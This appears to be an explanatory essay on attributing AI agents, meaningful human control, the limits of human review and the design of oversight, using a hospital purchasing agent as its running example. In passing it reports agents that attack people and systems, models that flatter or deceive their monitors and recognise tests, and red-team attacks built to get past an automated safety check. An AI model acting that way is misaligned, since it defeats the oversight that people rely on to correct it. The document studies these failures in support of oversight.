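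Even with better logs, Hugging Face probably could not have identified OpenAI on its own. The attribution depended on OpenAI having records of its own test, searching them and coming forward. California could then name OpenAI as a defendant when it sued in November over this and other alleged attacks. Who has to pay is a separate question, which Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, described as unanswered in August.

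A developer that tests dangerous capabilities should be able to match an outside report to a running test within minutes, and victims should know whom to call. In December, Parnes (2026) complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### Agents whose owner nobody can find

OpenAI could at least be identified. But when an agent published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, the maintainer could not tell who was behind it.

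An agent's name alone does little to tie it to a principal. In Arbel and colleagues' story about a home network in 2030, the agent that approved the fateful connection called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims it. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that someone could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery, but preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent actually sends. *AI Identity* adds that, because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, nobody can enforce one ID per copy without tying each ID to particular hardware.

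Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make attribution harder still because the developer doesn't see what the model is doing and can't withdraw access. For users who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a service that made it easy for websites to get the certificates used for secure connections. Honest users would probably sign up, but scammers have no reason to.

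The better place to require identification is the service the agent is trying to use. An anonymous agent running an open-weight model can't buy heparin from a wholesaler that requires a hospital's credential, but it can still post insults on a website that lets anyone publish. This suggests that identification will work best for purchases, payments and access to infrastructure, where services already have accounts and reasons to check them. It will do less to stop agents that break into systems or only need to publish.

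### Stolen credentials and shell companies

A stolen credential can be worse than none, because it points to an innocent party. Chan and colleagues warn that people falsely accused may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed, and say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use a credential, but they don't help when the owner lends it willingly, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

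A shell company can register an agent under its own name and pass every check, yet have no money and hide the people who control it. Arbel and colleagues compare tying agents to humans with the "know your customer" rules for banks, and cite a US law on reporting the real owners of certain businesses. A registry for high-stakes agents should require the same information, and probably proof of insurance.

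Someone also has to check the answers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This may be because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from certification.

### Privacy

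An identity provider that handles every login can see which services each agent uses, and when. This could reveal a hospital's suppliers or the illness of someone whose agent books medical appointments. Losing anonymity can also deter whistleblowers and put people at risk of harassment.

Some methods reveal less about the principal. South and colleagues suggest giving an agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that the services can't easily match their records. They also discuss verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that let the holder disclose only the relevant facts. A wholesaler could confirm that a licensed pharmacy is behind an order without learning which employee set up the agent. These methods add complexity, and someone must still be able to recover the full identity after a serious accident.

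The simplest protection is to require no identification where little is at stake. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly for large payments and for agents that contact people, and thought that agents without IDs should still be able to use services. That seems right for booking a table, but in high-stakes uses, exempting agents without IDs would defeat the purpose of requiring them.

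### Services that don't check, and services that refuse

The delegation token limits the agent's orders only if the wholesaler checks it. South and colleagues call such outside parties a critical point of failure. The hospital can reduce its dependence on them by enforcing the same limits in its own agent program, but that doesn't help if someone steals the token and uses it elsewhere.

Checking an agent's ID costs money and may turn away customers, so some services won't do it unless they have to. Governments could require IDs for certain transactions, such as large payments. Commercial pressure can also work. Secure web connections, for example, became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them.

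A service might also use identification as an excuse to keep agents out. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse who should decide whether a user's agent may operate the user's account. In their economic model, if the platform can refuse any agent, users and agent companies invest too little in useful automation, because the platform can later block them or demand a share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, some of the security and privacy risks fall on other people, and agent companies spend too little to prevent them.

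One proposal would require a platform to accept any agent that meets a set standard, including explicit authorisation from the user, records that others can audit and a way for the user to revoke access. The platform could still refuse agents that fall short. The simulations accompanying the proposal illustrate its reasoning and don't estimate the effect on any real platform.

This seems a reasonable trade-off for drug purchasing. The hospital could choose any agent that met the standard, and the wholesaler could refuse the rest. A wholesaler that ignored the token and filled an order outside its scope could easily have prevented the harm, so it should bear part of the cost.

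## What makes control over an agent meaningful

A valid credential can prove that a hospital takes responsibility for an order for blood thinners, but not that anyone there was able to prevent a bad order. That ability is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

### From autonomous weapons to philosophy

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Armed forces commonly required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this too loose because the operator may have little information, very little time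 and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on would meet the requirement without deciding anything.

Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition and no place in international humanitarian law, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons can both endorse the phrase, which probably helped it spread. But engineers can't build a system to meet it until somebody says what it requires. Much of the later work builds on an answer proposed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

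### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people have the control needed for moral responsibility if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug causes what they do but lacks this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two parts of this theory into two conditions for control over machines, tracking and tracing.

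A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very reliably, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

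A purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it always picks the supplier the hospital has used most often. For years this is also the supplier the pharmacists trust, so every order looks right. Then the pharmacists drop the supplier because of contaminated batches, but the agent keeps ordering from it because it has always followed the order history rather than the pharmacists' judgement.

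The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid a crash but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

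An agent can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Suppose the hospital's agent now follows the pharmacists' reasons correctly, and drops a supplier as soon as they do. The builder's engineers know it is reliable only with the current drug catalogue, but they assume the hospital will retest it if the catalogue changes. The chief pharmacist accepts responsibility for drug orders, but believes the agent works with any catalogue. Nobody both understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for its orders. The agent works well today, but nobody will retest it when the catalogue changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

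An arrangement can also meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. This would happen if the chief pharmacist knew that the agent only followed the order history and used the agent anyway, knowing she would answer for it. She would at least know to block the contaminated supplier by hand.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system safe or good. In another of their examples, a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it, so the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is clearly culpable.

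The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A hospital's finance department wants the cheapest supplier, while its pharmacists want one that never runs out. An agent that switches to the cheapest supplier tracks the finance department's reasons but not the pharmacists'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons count, and that the answer depends on the setting. For a high-stakes agent, somebody has to decide this before the agent starts work.

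Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with tracking, the degree to which the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. Tracking can be improved by changing the machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Similarly, a hospital could improve its agent's tracking by giving it a catalogue that lists only one strength of each drug.

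### Reasons that apply to many actions at once

Checking actions one by one can miss a failure of tracking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly and still ignore the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

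Their main example is an agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. Over a week, it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares a great deal about supervising students and would never have approved this pattern, yet no single refusal reveals it. Similarly, a purchasing agent could choose a sensible supplier for every order and still leave the hospital dependent on one factory.

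Baum and colleagues recommend writing down such commitments in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues would hold the principal answerable for the result even if the principal was not at fault, because the principal had the opportunity to take precautions.

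They argue that a human assistant picks up many of these commitments from colleagues and can confirm in conversation that they have understood, while an agent can't be relied on to do either. This may overstate the difference, since current models can already describe much of what professors owe their students. But somebody still has to specify which of two commitments comes first for this professor. The agenda also needs enforcement, such as a block on sending unpublished manuscripts, because otherwise it only records what the principal wanted.

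### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the individual overseer needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions:

1. Causal power: the overseer can do something that changes the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is only a pseudo-option.
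2. Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible remedies to choose well. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
3. Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have all the necessary power and knowledge and use them to make things worse.

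On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. So if a hospital gives its night pharmacist a button to cancel orders but no information about what each order is for, the pharmacist can't be effective, and the hospital can't fairly blame the pharmacist for a bad order.

People seem to feel less responsible for an outcome when they had no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not about how well they prevent accidents.

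An overseer's intentions depend partly on how the organisation designs the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must recruit the best candidates and also check the recruitment software for unfairness. A procurement officer whose bonus depends on savings would face a similar conflict when overseeing an agent that buys cheaply. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions can also discourage them from intervening. A pharmacist who has to file a report after every cancelled order, but not after an approved one, will find it easier to approve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that making the job more satisfying could encourage better intentions.

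### What later accounts add

Most later accounts list similar requirements in different words. Liu and Xu list understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and a way to change the result.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs an independent basis for judgement. This is important because a reviewer can have plenty of information that all comes from the agent. A pharmacist who sees only the agent's summary of an order will not find an error that the summary repeats. The pharmacist also needs the ward's request and the hospital's own drug list.

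*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to change the goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and goals for each part of the system that fit the overall goal. It also requires enough capacity, including time to react, to deal with whatever gets in the way.

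This definition focuses on what the principal wants to achieve rather than on the agent. A hospital that can switch off its purchasing agent within a second might still have lost control of its drug supply if nobody on the staff remembers how to order drugs without it.

Different tasks need different kinds of control. Li and colleagues, who proved that a monitor can't always detect drift from an agent's records alone, divide tasks into five tiers by where human judgement has to enter. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

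| Tier | Hospital example | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Matching invoices to orders | In writing the rules and testing the checking software, with little or no checking afterwards |
| Statistically auditable | Sorting suppliers' emails by urgency | In regular audits of samples, alongside continuous monitoring |
| Long and open-ended | Finding a new supplier, negotiating and ordering | At checkpoints along the way and before irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards where people are too slow |
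| Goal-generating | Deciding how much to spend on reserve stock | In setting and revising the goal, with AI as an adviser |
| Requiring a final sign-off | Releasing an order that a pharmacist must sign by law | In the sign-off, by someone with the evidence, time and power to refuse |

One job can belong to several tiers. For example, an agent that finds a heparin supplier and places the order needs checkpoints along the way, and perhaps a pharmacist's signature at the end.

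Li and colleagues also give a formula for how far apart the checkpoints can be. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that all the earlier steps were correct. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. If this must not fall below a target *t*, the longest permissible stretch between checkpoints is

*L* = ln *t* / ln *p*, rounded down.

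If each step is 95% reliable and the agent should have at least a 50% chance of reaching the next checkpoint without an error, a checkpoint is needed every 13 steps. The 100-step task in the example therefore needs eight checkpoints. If each one corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the chance that any of them fails to correct an error is at most 3.8%.

A target of 50% is far too low for ordering blood thinners. With a target of 99%, even steps that are 99.9% reliable would need a checkpoint every 10 steps. The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which the hospital would have to measure in its own pharmacy. It also doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a single irreversible step may need its own check no matter how reliable the agent is.

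### Four ways to exercise control

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. In high-stakes work, approving individual actions is at least as important as joint planning.

Limits set in advance work however fast the agent acts and add almost no overhead per action, as long as ordinary software enforces them. Instructions to the model are weaker; one developer in the study said the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes "tries to go on a tangent". The main weakness of limits is that somebody has to think of them. A $5,000 cap on each order would not stop a $400 order for the wrong strength of heparin.

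Requiring a person to approve each action can stop a problem that nobody foresaw, but only if the person sees the right details before the agent does something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. For example, a pharmacist who approves "restock heparin" hasn't checked which product code the agent will order.

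Live monitoring lets the agent act while a person watches and intervenes if necessary. It suits work that is slow enough to follow, such as a long negotiation with a supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt it can be effective when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents and sub-agents.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to prevent them, but it is the best way to find patterns like the professor's neglected students. The principal can also learn from it which limits to change. It works well when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a wrong order for gloves.

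A sensible arrangement uses limits for what the agent must never do, approval for the few actions that could cause serious harm, and monitoring and review for the rest. Even this takes work, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can be so burdensome that an autonomous agent is no longer worth having. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes current practice for placing almost all of this burden on users. An agent builder could spare its customers much of the work by supplying good default limits and an approval screen that shows the product code, strength and dose.

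### The timing test

Someone who intervenes while an agent is running has to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the agent stop. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence, and note that a late intervention may prevent further damage but leaves the earlier damage in place. This suggests a simple test. Intervention can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time to irreversible harm.

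Suppose the hospital's agent orders the wrong heparin at 1 a.m. The pharmacist sees the order at 8 a.m., takes 15 minutes to confirm the mistake and another 5 to cancel the order, so the cancellation comes 7 hours and 20 minutes after the order. The arrangement passes if the drug could not reach a patient before 2 p.m., 13 hours after the order.

Suppose the same agent also pays a fraudulent invoice by instant transfer at 1 a.m., and the thief moves the money abroad within ten minutes. The pharmacist, like anyone else who starts work at 8 a.m., cannot prevent the loss. The test therefore applies to each type of action rather than to the agent as a whole, because a hospital can have meaningful control over its agent's orders but none over its payments.

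The hospital could pass the test by shortening the time it takes someone to notice a problem, for example with an alert that wakes them up. Or it could lengthen the time before a payment goes out by holding all payments to new accounts until 9 a.m. Delay is often cheaper and more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. But it would be a bad solution for an emergency order of blood, where waiting is itself dangerous.

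If neither approach works, people have to exercise control before the agent acts, by setting limits or requiring approval. Automatic safeguards can also halt an agent at the first warning sign, before anyone understands the problem. People still have meaningful control over such a safeguard if they choose its trigger, test it and understand what it will miss.

The test should use slow response times, not average ones. If the hospital usually detects a bad order within an hour but takes three days over a holiday weekend, it should plan for three days.

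### How much one reviewer can check

Even if there is enough time to stop each action, there may be too many actions to review. Suppose an agent takes 600 consequential actions an hour, and a proper review of each takes 2 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 1,200 minutes of work every hour, which requires 20 people working without breaks. One person can review 30 actions an hour, or 5% of the total.

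Suppose also that 1% of the actions are harmful, or 6 an hour. If the reviewer checks 30 actions an hour at random, they will see on average only 0.3 of the harmful ones each hour, or about one every 3 hours and 20 minutes, and will not see the other 5.7.

Sterz and colleagues suggest using support tools to select which outputs a person should review. If a filter flags 5% of the actions and captures 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer sees 4.8 harmful actions an hour instead of 0.3, or 16 times as many for the same amount of work.

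| Method | Actions reviewed per hour | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything (20 people) | 600 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sample (1 person) | 30 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Filter (1 person) | 30 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful action, which reviewers often don't. The filter also misses 1.2 harmful actions an hour, or almost 29 a day if the agent runs around the clock. That might be acceptable if the agent orders stationery but not if it orders anaesthetics, so drug orders should probably go to a pharmacist whether or not the filter flags them.

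Another problem is that 30 flagged actions fill the reviewer's entire hour. Flags won't arrive exactly every two minutes, so a queue will form and keep growing. If flagged actions wait for approval, the agent's work slows down. If they go ahead in the meantime, the queue adds to the time to detect and may make the arrangement fail the timing test. The hospital would need a second reviewer, a filter that flags fewer actions, or a slower agent.

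It is also hard to know whether the filter captures 80%. The reviewer sees only the actions the filter flags, so someone also has to sample the other 570. Checking 30 of them an hour would find a missed harmful action about once every 16 hours. Random sampling is therefore necessary to test the filter, even though it is a poor way to catch individual harms.

### What EU law and Singapore's guidance require

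Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

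These duties match Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well. The ability to override a system is a form of causal power, and understanding the system's limits is part of epistemic access. Intentions are largely absent from the duties, although the threat of fines may influence them. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the heparin case, the input included a catalogue that listed two strengths under nearly the same name.

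The Act doesn't define effective oversight or set review times or staffing levels, so standards bodies and courts will have to work out what counts as effective. A company with one reviewer for 600 actions an hour would have to judge whether its oversight was effective, and a court might later disagree.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed high-risk areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems linked to products that EU safety laws already cover. Articles 14 and 26(2) might never apply to a hospital's purchasing agent, because it may not count as high-risk.

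Singapore has gone further by writing guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The framework recommends that organisations choose suitable uses for agents, limit an agent's autonomy and access before it starts, and define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. It also recommends testing agents, controlling which services they can reach, and giving users the information and training to use them responsibly. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Version 1.5, published on 20 May, added guidance on agents that operate in physical spaces such as warehouses, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance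 for physical systems*.

IMDA, the Singaporean authority that developed the framework, recognises that an approval step may not be enough. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that human oversight remains effective. A hospital could run such an audit by planting wrong orders among the real ones and counting how many the pharmacist stops, as long as its software prevents the planted orders from reaching the wholesaler.

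## Why human oversight often fails to give control

In 2026, Anthropic tested how well people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, the agent normally asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with one to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

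Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, since the code wasn't theirs. But they were paid professionals who knew someone was evaluating them, though they didn't know on what.

Suppose again that an agent takes 6 harmful actions an hour and a filter sends 4.8 of them to a reviewer. A reviewer who recognised 13.6% of those would stop about 0.65 an hour, and the remaining 5.35 of the original 6 would go ahead. A pharmacist checking drug orders may do much better, but the hospital would have to measure the pharmacist's detection rate to know.

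### Automation bias and fading attention

People sometimes miss a problem they would have caught on their own, because they wait for a machine to point it out. This is one form of automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. One group had an automated aid that alerted them to events, and the other monitored the instruments unaided. When the aid failed to raise an alert, the group using it missed 41% of the events, while the unaided group missed 3%.

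People can still be better off with the aid. If they respond to every alert and the aid overlooks fewer than about 7% of events, they will miss less than 3% of all events. But it is a mistake to count on them to catch the events the aid misses.

Attention also fades when little happens. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional irregular jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply within the first half hour and stayed low. Anthropic's testers got worse too, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on.

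Frequent false alarms can turn approval into a habit. In the 1980s, software faults often paused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. They did the same when other faults led to massive overdoses. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

### How people supervise AI agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully people review requests.

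By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run any command, or almost any, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission requests switched off.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users.

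Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Some users may have disliked that setting from the start but taken a while to change it.

The extra interruptions are partly reassuring because they suggest that experienced users are still watching. But these figures don't measure how often those users stepped in early enough to prevent harm.

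Reviewers of finished work seem to relax as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

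Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but look just as closely. They accept, however, that the agents' code may have improved, which would also lead to fewer comments. The fall in comments is therefore not conclusive evidence of habit.

A more basic problem is the number of agents a company may have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies expanding their use of agents and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had thousands of agents, many created by employees without technical training, and the practitioners said it could be difficult for humans to oversee every one. They also worried about agents that connect to other companies' agents, and one asked where the "kill switch in the chain" was.

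In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automated safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews can't show how common these problems are. But makers of agents describe similar problems. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which presents a feature of the programming tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

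The agent itself can make supervision harder. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that models may flatter or deceive the people who are supposed to monitor them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

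### Policies that assume oversight works

Lawmakers often require human oversight without asking for evidence that people can provide it. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input.

Green found two flaws in these policies. First, people seem unable to do what the policies expect of them. In London, for example, police officers overrated the matches suggested by a facial-recognition system. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. That promise creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

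Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and support any proposed human oversight with evidence. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval. Under a similar rule for high-stakes agents, a hospital could count a pharmacist's approval as a safeguard only after showing that pharmacists catch wrong orders.

The review mostly concerns algorithms that advise an official, who then decides. Overseeing an agent is probably harder, because the agent can act many times before anyone checks what it has done. Even so, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

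### Why pilots rarely abort a bad landing

Someone can have the duty and the means to stop something and still not do it. Airlines generally require pilots to break off a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of those and continue the other 97%.

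*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used surveys of pilots and managers to examine why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around. Pilots considered the criteria for a go-around unrealistic and had little awareness of the risks of landing anyway. Managers knew little about the problem and mostly did nothing about it. Most unstable approaches also end in a normal landing, which presumably teaches pilots that they can ignore the rule.

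Some of the pilots who continued their landings may have been right. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis think the criteria may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. A pharmacist could face a similar choice if the hospital required them to cancel every order that departs from the approved list. If most of these orders are harmless substitutions, and cancelling one leaves a ward short of medicine, the pharmacist will probably start letting them through.

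People may fail to stop a machine even in an obvious emergency. In a 2026 case that Perez describes, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button.

### The moral crumple zone

A person with little control over a machine may still get the blame for what it does. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technological system instead of a person.

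One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring filter problem. Early news coverage nevertheless focused on human error.

Elish also discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

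Uber's software was driving the car. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was still roughly 110 metres away. But it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only lessen a crash it couldn't prevent, and relied on the operator to intervene.

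The operator could have taken over at any time. She was watching a video on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

Uber controlled how the software worked, what backups it had and who supervised it. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking because, Streetsblog USA reports, the braking wasn't compatible with its self-driving system. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk of operators becoming complacent or developed effective ways to prevent it.

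Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected some operator to look away eventually. Even then, a second operator or the Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber used neither. Any system that divides liability according to control would have to hold Uber liable for omitting these safeguards, as well as the operator for watching a video.

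### Designing the system around the person's role

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price see a use for human oversight despite such failures. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers should specify what the human is for and then design the whole system around that role. A person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, explain decisions to the people they affect, or slow the process down.

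These roles need different arrangements. A pharmacist checking for wrong strengths of heparin needs the ward's original request and few enough orders to read each one properly. A manager who has to explain a mistake to a patient's family needs good records, but doesn't have to see every order in advance.

An automated check may catch dangerous commands better than human reviewers do. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. The human testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Requiring human approval on top of the check would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 and interrupted people throughout their work.

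Anthropic made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The developer Simon Willison quotes company staff saying almost everyone there uses it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The automated check at first missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

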